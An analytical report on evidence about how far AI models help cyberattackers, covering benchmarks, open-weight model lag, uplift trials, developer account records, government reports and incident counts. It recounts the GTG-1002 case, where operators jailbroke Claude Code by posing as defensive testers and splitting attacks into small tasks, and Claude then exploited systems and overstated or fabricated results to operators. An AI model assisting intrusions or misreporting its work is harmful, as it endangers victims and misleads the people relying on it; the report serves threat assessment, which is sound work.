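Sceptics' favourite evidence that attackers did not need Mythos came from the startup AISLE. It gave smaller, cheaper models the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of these vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested recognised a fairly simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, even though the prompt hinted at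 its location.

Critics replied that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model flags the flawed one 90 per cent of the time and each sound one 5 per cent of the time. The model would look excellent if tested only on the flawed function, but it would raise about 500 false alarms if run on the whole program. A recognition test therefore needs to include plenty of sound code before anyone can infer much from it about how well a model searches a whole program. AISLE also asked the models only to reason about exploits, so it did not test whether they could build one that works.

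In a test closer to an unaided search, the security company Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the same two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

AISLE reasonably answers that attackers need not search unaided either. Software can split a program into pieces, pick out the suspicious ones and give them to a cheap model. AISLE later used this method to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with small models, though it did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one. The study therefore supports the claim that a good search system can make up for a weaker model on simpler flaws, which is narrower than the claim sceptics drew from it. AISLE sells such a system, so some caution is warranted, but Hadrian's experience suggests the same. A group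 that can build or download a search system would gain less from Mythos than a beginner who types a single sentence.

The search of curl, where Mythos found only one low-severity flaw after several AI scanners had checked the code, is probably the closest thing in the Glasswing record to a comparison with existing tools. But a tool that runs last has fewer flaws left to find. If Mythos had run first, the older scanners might have done just as poorly. A fair comparison would run each tool on the code as it stood before any of them had checked it.

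Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the opposite experience. Techzine reports that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and raised remarkably few false alarms. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new classes of flaw. A browser has far more code than a data-transfer library and does many more things with untrusted input, so there is more to find. We can't tell from the 271 how many an older model would have found with the same money and attention. The curl result is therefore good evidence that Mythos adds little where other AI tools have already searched thoroughly. Mozilla's result is good evidence that much important software had not been searched that thoroughly by April, and attackers can choose to target that software.

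### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones as a lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

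The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

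Other estimates are close to these. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* relies on Epoch's cyber index for the later GLM-5.3. The four teams used overlapping sets of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

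The security companies Semgrep and Graphistry found no gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They tested security investigation and finding flaws, whereas CAISI found its largest gap in building exploits. Open models may well have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at building exploits.

A short lag in months can still mean a large difference in what open and closed models can do. Lyptus also estimates that since 2024 the length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months, so a model 5.7 months behind that trend would manage tasks about half as long. When closed models make a sudden jump, as they did in April, the difference grows at once. GLM-5.2 was four months behind by the usual method but reached only 37 per cent of Mythos's score on ExploitBench. AISI warned that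 its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks. Anthropic then tested it, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent), against 56 of 410 (13.7 per cent) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On this test, Mythos Preview no longer offered much uplift to anyone able to download and run GLM-5.3. Anthropic had a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 was, because it was testing a competitor and arguing that open weights are dangerous, but it was also admitting that its own restricted model had lost most of its lead.

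Z.ai's own figures warrant more caution. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test using known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case a lead on it means little.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had found for an open-weight model. The scenarios include monitoring and dead ends. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot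 the planted change without much understanding of security. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation may inflate scores for finding flaws on both sides of the comparison. Memorisation would help less with software the model has never seen.

Epoch ran a more realistic test of GLM-5.3. When a software project publishes a fix, an attacker can work out the flaw from it before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed.

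Epoch meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but its researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including setting up a test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to do some of that setup. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after Epoch spent roughly the same amount. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The Firefox result shows that a model anyone can download has this capability. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how much a skilled person or an older model could have achieved with the same fixes, time and money.

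Hacktron's *php2shell* found a clearer advantage for closed models. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws of October 2026 and asked them to adapt it to a different target. The two closed models succeeded within hours, while GLM-5.3 got only part of the way and two other open models made less progress. This is a vendor's result on one target, which is too little evidence to quantify the gap. The result is consistent with Anthropic's comparison, because the closed models here included Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, and open models can catch up with last spring's model while still being well behind this autumn's.

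Lower prices can make up for some of the lag. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts help only with tasks the cheaper model can sometimes complete.

Comparisons with open models go out of date quickly. In July 2025 the security firm Forescout tested 16 open-source models and found them all poor at discovering and exploiting flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*. Anyone using that result a year later would have greatly overestimated what a new closed model added. The supply of open models can also slow. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without open weights in November 2026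 and promised to release them once it had finished strengthening the model's security, but gave no date.

Attacks also may not visibly change when a model catches up on a test. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and, a month after its weights came out, little seemed to have changed. After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to this view but conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence to come. His original argument relied on only one month of observation, which is a short time for attackers to adopt the model and for victims to notice.

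### Testing people with and without the model

All these comparisons are between models. A human uplift trial measures how much better people do when they have the model, which is closer to the definition of uplift. Researchers recruit people at several skill levels, such as programmers with no security training, junior security staff and professional penetration testers. Within each level, they randomly assign people to a group with the new model or a control group without it, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

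Participants with the model and those in the control group get the same task on a simulated network, the same time limit, internet access and ordinary security tools. The uplift is the difference between the groups in the share who finish, how far they get or how long they take. The trial measures the effect of AI as a whole if the control group has no AI, and what the new model adds if the control group can use the best open-weight model. With a third group, researchers could measure both. They also have to decide whether participants get the public version of the model or one with its safeguards off.

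Such trials need many people. Suppose 10 per cent of novices finish with the internet alone and 30 per cent finish with the model. The researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A trial with two groups at each of three skill levels would therefore need about 360 people. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would take about 350 people per group. Professional penetration testers are expensive, so a trial may have too few of them to rule out a useful effect on experts.

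*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a study of a single participant, who was also one of its two authors. She was a computer science student with about six years' experience of operating computer systems but none of hacking. Over almost a year she learned to use an AI agent for security work, practised on beginners' puzzles, and then tried five puzzles from an Austrian competition. The paper compares her results with self-reported results from a survey of 29 people who had tried the same puzzles.

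Schachner and Wachter concluded that the agent lowered the barrier to entry by giving her an overview and guidance. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the study how large the effect is or whether it would hold for other novices. She had months of practice and was not randomly assigned to use AI. Only 31 per cent of the survey group said they had no experience of working AI into what they did, so it was not a control group without AI. The researchers recognised that the main limit was the sample of one person, and declined to run significance tests on it. The study also began at the end of 2024, with much weaker models than those of 2026. It is extremely weak evidence of how much current models help novices attack companies.

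Newer models may also make such trials less informative, because the person does less of the work. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, for $20.40. If a novice could supply those 20 minutes as well as an expert, human skill would hardly matter for that task. A trial could test this by adding a group in which the model works alone. If the novices do no better than that group, they contribute little beyond deciding to attack.

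## Finding out how attackers use AI models

Tests and trials show what people could do with a model, but finding out what criminals and spies actually do with one requires evidence from real attacks. Everyone who collects this evidence sees only part of it. AI developers can read what their own customers type, investigators can examine what intruders leave behind, and academics can read what criminals write to each other. Governments and compilers of public lists depend heavily on what others choose to report.

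### Developers' account records

When someone uses a closed model, each request goes to servers that the developer or its partners run, and the developer can search the requests for signs of misuse. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay reviewing the available evidence, rates records of these requests as the clearest and most detailed source on AI use in attacks. The developer can see what an attacker asked for, in what order, and often for what purpose, all of which everyone else has to infer.

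*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69 per cent had asked Claude to help develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. The share of accounts that the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

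Chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise across hundreds of accounts, but a change in which accounts Anthropic caught might explain some of it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned. The risk score counts potential harm as well as observed harm, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The study is good evidence of what attackers ask Claude for, but much weaker evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

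A developer's records also don't cover what attackers do elsewhere. An attacker can split the work between several developers' models, so that no developer sees the whole attack. The most serious gap is with open-weight models, which an attacker can run on their own or rented computers. The prompts and answers then never pass through the developer's systems, so the developer has nothing to search and no account to ban. If the attacker uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, that company may keep records, but the developer still has none.

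Britain's NCSC has already observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Attackers have more reason to switch to open models as these catch up with closed ones, or as closed models refuse more requests. A developer could then see misuse of its own models fall while AI-assisted attacks rise overall.

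### The GTG-1002 report

The best-known case from account records is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

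The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run code. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was doing defensive testing. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's web summary of the report.

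Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. It inferred this from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The human therefore did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work in that example, measured by time. But this leaves out the time people spent choosing targets and building the software, both of which the campaign required.

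The figure also does not measure uplift, so it does not mean that the group would have achieved only 10 to 20 per cent as much without Claude. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security-testing tools, which a team of people could also have used, though more slowly. Estimating uplift would require knowing how many people the group could have assigned to the job and how much they would have achieved.

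Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators who use account records face the same problem, because a model's report of a successful break-in does not prove that one happened. This is a good reason to rely on the handful of intrusions that Anthropic validated rather than the number that Claude claimed.

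Anthropic's web summary originally misstated the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which means the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it supports the claim that software was issuing the commands. But ordinary scripts can also send several requests per second. The evidence that an AI model was making the decisions comes from the content of the requests, which only Anthropic could read.

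Critics outside Anthropic objected that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses an intruder used or the digital fingerprints of the intruder's files. Other defenders can search their own networks for these indicators, and may then find more victims or confirm the attribution independently. Without them, the public had to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how many intrusions took place.

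Anthropic's defence is that it gave information to those who could act on it. It says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Guru and colleagues say the company continually shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. Technical signatures of the attackers' tools might have been of little use, since legitimate testers use the same tools, although the addresses of the group's servers could have helped. Anthropic also volunteered facts that weakened its account, including that Claude fabricated information and that the company could see only the use of its own model.

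Private sharing may protect victims, but it does not help outsiders judge the published claims. Anthropic's report is strong evidence that someone used Claude to run most steps of real intrusions, because Anthropic had the actual requests sent to the model. The attribution to China is harder to assess from what Anthropic published. The report is also weak evidence of impact, because nobody has shown how many of the intrusions would have happened without Claude.

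### Traces left by intruders

Investigators who examine a victim's systems start from the attack, so they can sometimes detect the use of a model whose developer has no records. Some malware contains explicit instructions to contact a language model. One example is LAMEHUG, which asks a model for new code while an attack is under way. Occasionally investigators get even closer. The security firm Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and found the attacker's standing instructions to Claude Code, its permissions file and the project folder, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*

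Investigators usually have only indirect evidence that an attacker used a model, such as code comments that read as if a model wrote them, or activity too fast for a person. But human programmers sometimes write similar comments, simple scripts are also fast, and attackers can remove or fake these signs. Even proof that a model wrote the code does not show whether the attacker could have written it without help.

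Agents can also be hard to recognise from their individual actions. Italy's national incident response team found that each action looks like normal traffic, so defenders have to consider the source, frequency and order of requests. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports this finding alongside the Swiss cases discussed below.

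Forensic evidence exists only for attacks that somebody notices and investigates. Victims and the firms they hire to investigate often keep the results to themselves, and many investigations stop before anyone asks whether the attacker used AI. The essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 per cent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Combining sources gives the most complete picture. Google's threat intelligence group, for example, compares records of how people use its Gemini models with forensic evidence from real incidents.

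### What criminals write to each other

Criminals discuss their tools on forums and in chat channels, and researchers can read much of what they write. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a collection of more than 100 million posts covering over 15 years. It examines discussion of AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025, and finds a great deal of interest but little disruption.

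Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* describes findings that Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented at a London conference. Many aspiring criminals were experimenting with ChatGPT and Claude and excitedly reporting what they had discovered, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use the tools effectively for crime. Sellers also offered "dark AI" products, advertised as models built or adapted for crime, which created some early enthusiasm but had made little impact.

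People who could already program used AI much as ordinary programmers do, to check for errors and look up code. AI coding tools helped novices little compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Hughes and colleagues add that beginners join these communities partly for company and status, which a chatbot that teaches hacking does not provide. AI made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

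Collier's explanation is that most of the programming in cybercrime is the administration and basic engineering that any small company needs, rather than hacking. Criminals can get help with this work without tricking a model into breaking its rules. If he is right, account records miss much of the help that criminals get from AI, because a request to fix a payment page looks the same whether the page belongs to a shop or a fraudster.

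The study deliberately left out states and serious organised crime groups. Skilled criminals also have good reason not to describe their methods on a forum, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do. The study period ends before Mythos Preview and the much stronger open-weight models of summer 2026.

Hughes and colleagues are in turn sceptical of companies' reports, because security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon and generally do not publish their data. They cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's espionage report that suggests such uses of AI often fail. Anthropic reported a handful of successes among about 30 targets, which is consistent with this. But we do not know how often skilled human spies get into comparable targets, so we cannot conclude that Claude did worse than people would have.

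Later cases look very different from the forum discussions. In May 2026, Google reported that a crime group had used AI to find a zero-day. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a cybercriminal had sent AI agents to break into more than 100 companies autonomously. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. The Center for AI Safety relays both October reports. Microsoft counted the organisations targeted, and the hacker may have broken into far fewer.

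These cases are consistent with the forum study's findings about 2022 to 2025, but they show that those findings are a poor guide to late 2026. In that study, Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology but is good at adapting mature products from legitimate industry. The cases fit this explanation, because ARTEX and similar tools began as software for authorised security testing. Once a skilled person has built such a tool, less skilled people can run it. A forum member who could not guide a chatbot through an attack might manage to start a packaged agent that needs no guidance.

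Hughes and colleagues had described something similar as a hypothetical extreme, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person automate what now takes a group. The October cases are a step in that direction. Google's case shows that a criminal group can use AI for a different task, finding a zero-day, but a single case is not evidence that many groups do.

### Government reports and the rise since September

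A national security agency can combine victims' reports with intelligence and its own work on incidents. The NCSC, for example, received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 337 of which needed its support, according to ITPro. It sees many cases that never become public. But such agencies usually publish their conclusions without the underlying cases, so outsiders cannot check how they decided that an attacker had used AI.

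On 24 November 2026, the NCSC announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Press accounts give no figure for the rise. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These are packages such as ARTEX that let AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

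Attackers got in through familiar weaknesses: passwords and keys that programmers had left in stored code, default or missing login checks, and badly configured systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the frameworks mostly did not use known software vulnerabilities. Anyone who monitored only the catalogue of CVEs would have missed this rise, because a password left in stored code is not a software flaw and has no entry there. Installing updates would not have removed these weaknesses either.

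The NCSC said that the frameworks gave attackers no new capability. It used the phrase "an uplift in capability" to mean that, compared with people working without them, the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale.

Suppose a criminal working by hand targets 20 companies a month and breaks into 5 per cent of them, or one company. With AI agents, the same criminal targets 2,000 a month and breaks into 1 per cent, or 20 companies. If each attempt by the agents costs $2, each break-in costs $200. The agents succeed one-fifth as often as the criminal did by hand, but the number of break-ins rises twentyfold. A test that measured only the success rate would rank the agents below the human and fail to show the increase in harm.

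Such growth has limits, because the number of neglected systems is finite and owners may fix them once attacks become common. The NCSC believes that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also describes the frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Clumsy, automated attackers are the easiest to recognise as AI users, so the NCSC has probably missed quieter ones.

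Some of the rise may also have come from defenders recognizing more of the attacks. They learned what to look for from the publicity around ARTEX in October, which included an FBI warning, and some victims may then have re-examined incidents from September. The security firm Infrawatch separately counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, but this does not settle the question, because legitimate testers also use the frameworks and the count does not show how many of the machines attacked anyone.

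Switzerland gave more specific figures in the same week. On 26 November Florian Schütz, the head of its cybersecurity agency, said the agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, the first in the country, and that four had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded, without causing major disruption. Two days earlier, the agency had said the agents had gained access in every case then known. A failed attack may have come to light in between, but neither statement explains the change, according to The Hacker News.

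Four of the five reported attacks succeeded, but this doesn't give the success rate of AI agents, because victims came forward voluntarily and a company that repels an attack may not notice it or may see no reason to report it. If Swiss organisations had also repelled 400 unreported attacks, the true rate would be about 1 per cent. The cases do show that attackers using AI agents have broken into infrastructure operators in Switzerland, which has an agency able to confirm it. The agency has not said who the attackers were or which tools they used.

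Italy's incident response team reported that week on cases it had observed first-hand, in which AI agents broke into many systems within hours. The rise is more likely to be real given that three governments agree on it. Their reports are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because the agencies may be seeing the same campaigns and can read each other's warnings.

### Grading the evidence that attackers used AI

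*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It grades each case by the strength of the evidence for this.

| Grade | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as account records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 |
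| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that appears to come from a model | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or depends on an attacker's own claim | 33 |

The October attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets shows the need for such grades. The Center for AI Safety reports significant speculation that the attackers used AI, but no public confirmation. Researchers could build a similar attack cheaply with AI, which makes the speculation plausible but is not evidence of what these attackers did. On present evidence, the case would belong in the lowest grade at best.

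A high grade means that the attackers very probably used AI, even if it made little difference. The confirmed cases include a deepfake video call to the engineering company Arup, which deceived a person rather than exploiting a software flaw. AI only assisted a human in 197 of the 289 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack by itself in 25. The last two figures are a better starting point than the total for readers interested in autonomous hacking.

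The grade also does not show how many organisations have examined a case. Two or more independent publishers have reported 57 of the cases, one publisher has reported 201, and 31 are known only through another incident database. A "confirmed" case can still depend on a single company, because often only the model's developer has the records.

A large number of articles about a case does not replace independent evidence. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the GTG-1002 campaign as an incident that caused actual harm. The press articles it cites, one of which repeats the 80 to 90 per cent figure, appeared on the day of Anthropic's announcement, so the classification adds little independent support to the company's claims. Automated classification can add further errors.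 MIT warns that its tool for viewing AI incidents uses a language model to classify reports that people submitted to another database.

Reporting bias is the difference between the attacks that happen and the attacks that people hear about. The ledger contains 5 cases from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace 2026 would end with about 200, or 2.5 times as many as 2025. The compilers themselves warn that they count published reports, and several things have to happen before an attack becomes one:

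published cases = attacks using AI × share noticed × share recognised as using AI × share published

Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks in each of two years, and victims notice half of them each year. In the first year, investigators recognise the AI in 20 per cent of the noticed attacks, and someone publishes 10 per cent of those, or ten cases. In the second year, investigators recognise it in 40 per cent, and someone publishes 12.5 per cent of those, or 25 cases. There are 2.5 times as many published cases in the second year, although the number of attacks has not changed. These numbers are invented, but investigators did have more reason to look for AI in 2026, and journalists more reason to write about it.

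The mix of cases is somewhat better evidence of change than their number. AI carried out attack work, either semi-autonomously or by itself, in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. More thorough reporting of all kinds of attack would have left this share about the same. Reporters may prefer stories about autonomous agents to stories about well-written phishing emails, which could raise the share even if the attacks themselves had not changed. But the NCSC and the Italian team saw the same shift in incidents that reached them directly. Autonomous attacks have therefore very probably become more common in 2026, though these sources don't show by how much.

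Identifying which models contributed is even harder. No model is named in 170 of the 289 cases. Developers can most easily supply a name when the attacker used a closed model through an account, so cases involving open-weight models are probably overrepresented among the unnamed ones. A ranking of models by the number of attacks in the ledger would partly reflect how closely developers monitor their users and how much they publish.

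## Counting attacks and losses

We need counts of attacks and losses to judge whether companies now suffer more attacks, or lose more money, than they would have without AI. Proof that attackers used AI in particular cases is not enough. The available counts measure very different things, and the table lists them from the furthest from harm to the closest.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise while the next measure does not |
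|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaws | Entries in the CVE catalogue | Researchers report more flaws, but attackers ignore most of them |
| Exploitation attempts | Tries that sensors detect, such as the millions against PHP in October 2026 | Attackers try the same few flaws on more machines |
| Known exploited flaws | Flaws that the US agency CISA lists because attackers have used them | Attackers use more flaws, each against fewer victims |
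| Confirmed intrusions | Cases in which investigators find that an attacker got in | Defenders remove the intruders before they do much damage |
| Severe incidents | Intrusions that disrupt important services or expose sensitive data | Victims recover cheaply, or the intruder wants secrets rather than money |
| Money lost | Thefts, ransoms, repairs and lost business | |

The order is only approximate, because an attacker with a stolen password skips the first three measures. For example, the National Law Review's *Compromised Credentials Responsible for 50% of Ransomware Attacks* reports that the number of known exploited flaws that CISA tracked fell by 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter, Beazley Security, part of an insurance group, saw a sharp rise in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. August accounted for 26 per cent of the ransomware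 incidents of the previous half-year, compared with about 17 per cent if they had been spread evenly. The most common way in was a valid password for a company's remote-access system, so anyone who relied on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would have thought the danger was falling.

The number of attackers is also a poor guide to the number of victims. IBM counted 49 per cent more active ransomware and extortion groups in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of publicly disclosed victims rose by only about 12 per cent, according to IT-Online's *AI-driven attacks escalate as basic gaps leave enterprises exposed* (2026). The average group therefore had about a quarter fewer disclosed victims. IBM describes many of the groups as small and short-lived.

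### Official counts

Britain's NCSC publishes three of its counts each year, and they often move in different directions. The figures for the two earlier years come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns* and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the figures for the latest year come from ITPro.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
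|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In 2025 reports fell by 12 per cent while nationally significant incidents more than doubled. In 2026 reports rose by 6 per cent while nationally significant incidents fell by 61 per cent. In both years, someone who knew only the number of reports would have been wrong about whether severe harm was rising or falling. The 2026 fall in nationally significant incidents might mean that there were fewer serious attacks, that a few campaigns in 2025 had hit many victims at once, or that the NCSC sorted its cases differently.

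The latest figures stop on 31 August 2026, so they do not show whether there was a surge in October. The November warning from the NCSC's chief executive does not show this either, because he spoke only of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026).

Losses are even less stable. *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, records 1,249 incidents and direct losses of NZ$12.4 million, more than double the previous quarter's losses. *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* records 9 per cent fewer incidents and a 75 per cent fall in losses, to NZ$3.2 million. Only about 300 victims a quarter stated an amount, so a few large thefts can determine the total. The number of incidents barely changed in early 2026, but *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* (2026) lists three "highly significant"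 incidents, after two quarters with none.

All these counts depend on victims coming forward. The British government also surveys businesses directly, which reaches victims who reported nothing. In the 2025–26 survey, 43 per cent of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*. The share affected by ransomware fell from 3 to 1 per cent. But the share reporting lost revenue or a lower share price rose from 2 to 5 per cent, so more businesses may have suffered financial damage even though attacks had not become more common. The government published the survey in the spring, too early for it to show any effect of Mythos or the open-weight models that followed.

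### The Reuters survey of October 2026

The broadest evidence on October is the Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, which The Business Times published in full. Most firms reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 per cent. Some compared October with October 2025, and others with the rest of 2026.

| Firm | Change in incidents, October 2026 | Compared with |
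|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Up about two thirds (incidents or critical cases) | October 2025 or another comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
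| Sophos | Flat, with billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Seven of these firms gave a clear change from October 2025, and the median change was 41 per cent. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reported the survey as showing that breaches had doubled, but a doubling is the top of the range that many firms gave. Two other figures, a fivefold rise at GuidePoint Security and a threefold rise at the cloud security company Wiz, are for calls and requests for help. A worried customer may call after reading about a new flaw, even if no one has broken in.

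The firms gave percentages rather than numbers of cases, so we cannot add their figures together. A tripling at a small firm may mean fewer extra victims than a 27 per cent rise at a large one.

Rapid7's result matters most for judging harm, because it separates severe incidents from the rest. In an invented example, a firm handles 1,000 cases in October 2025, of which 50 are critical, and 1,410 a year later, again with 50 critical. Cases have risen by 41 per cent, but the critical share has fallen from 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent. If each critical case costs $5 million and every other case $20,000, total losses rise by 3 per cent, from $269 million to $277 million.

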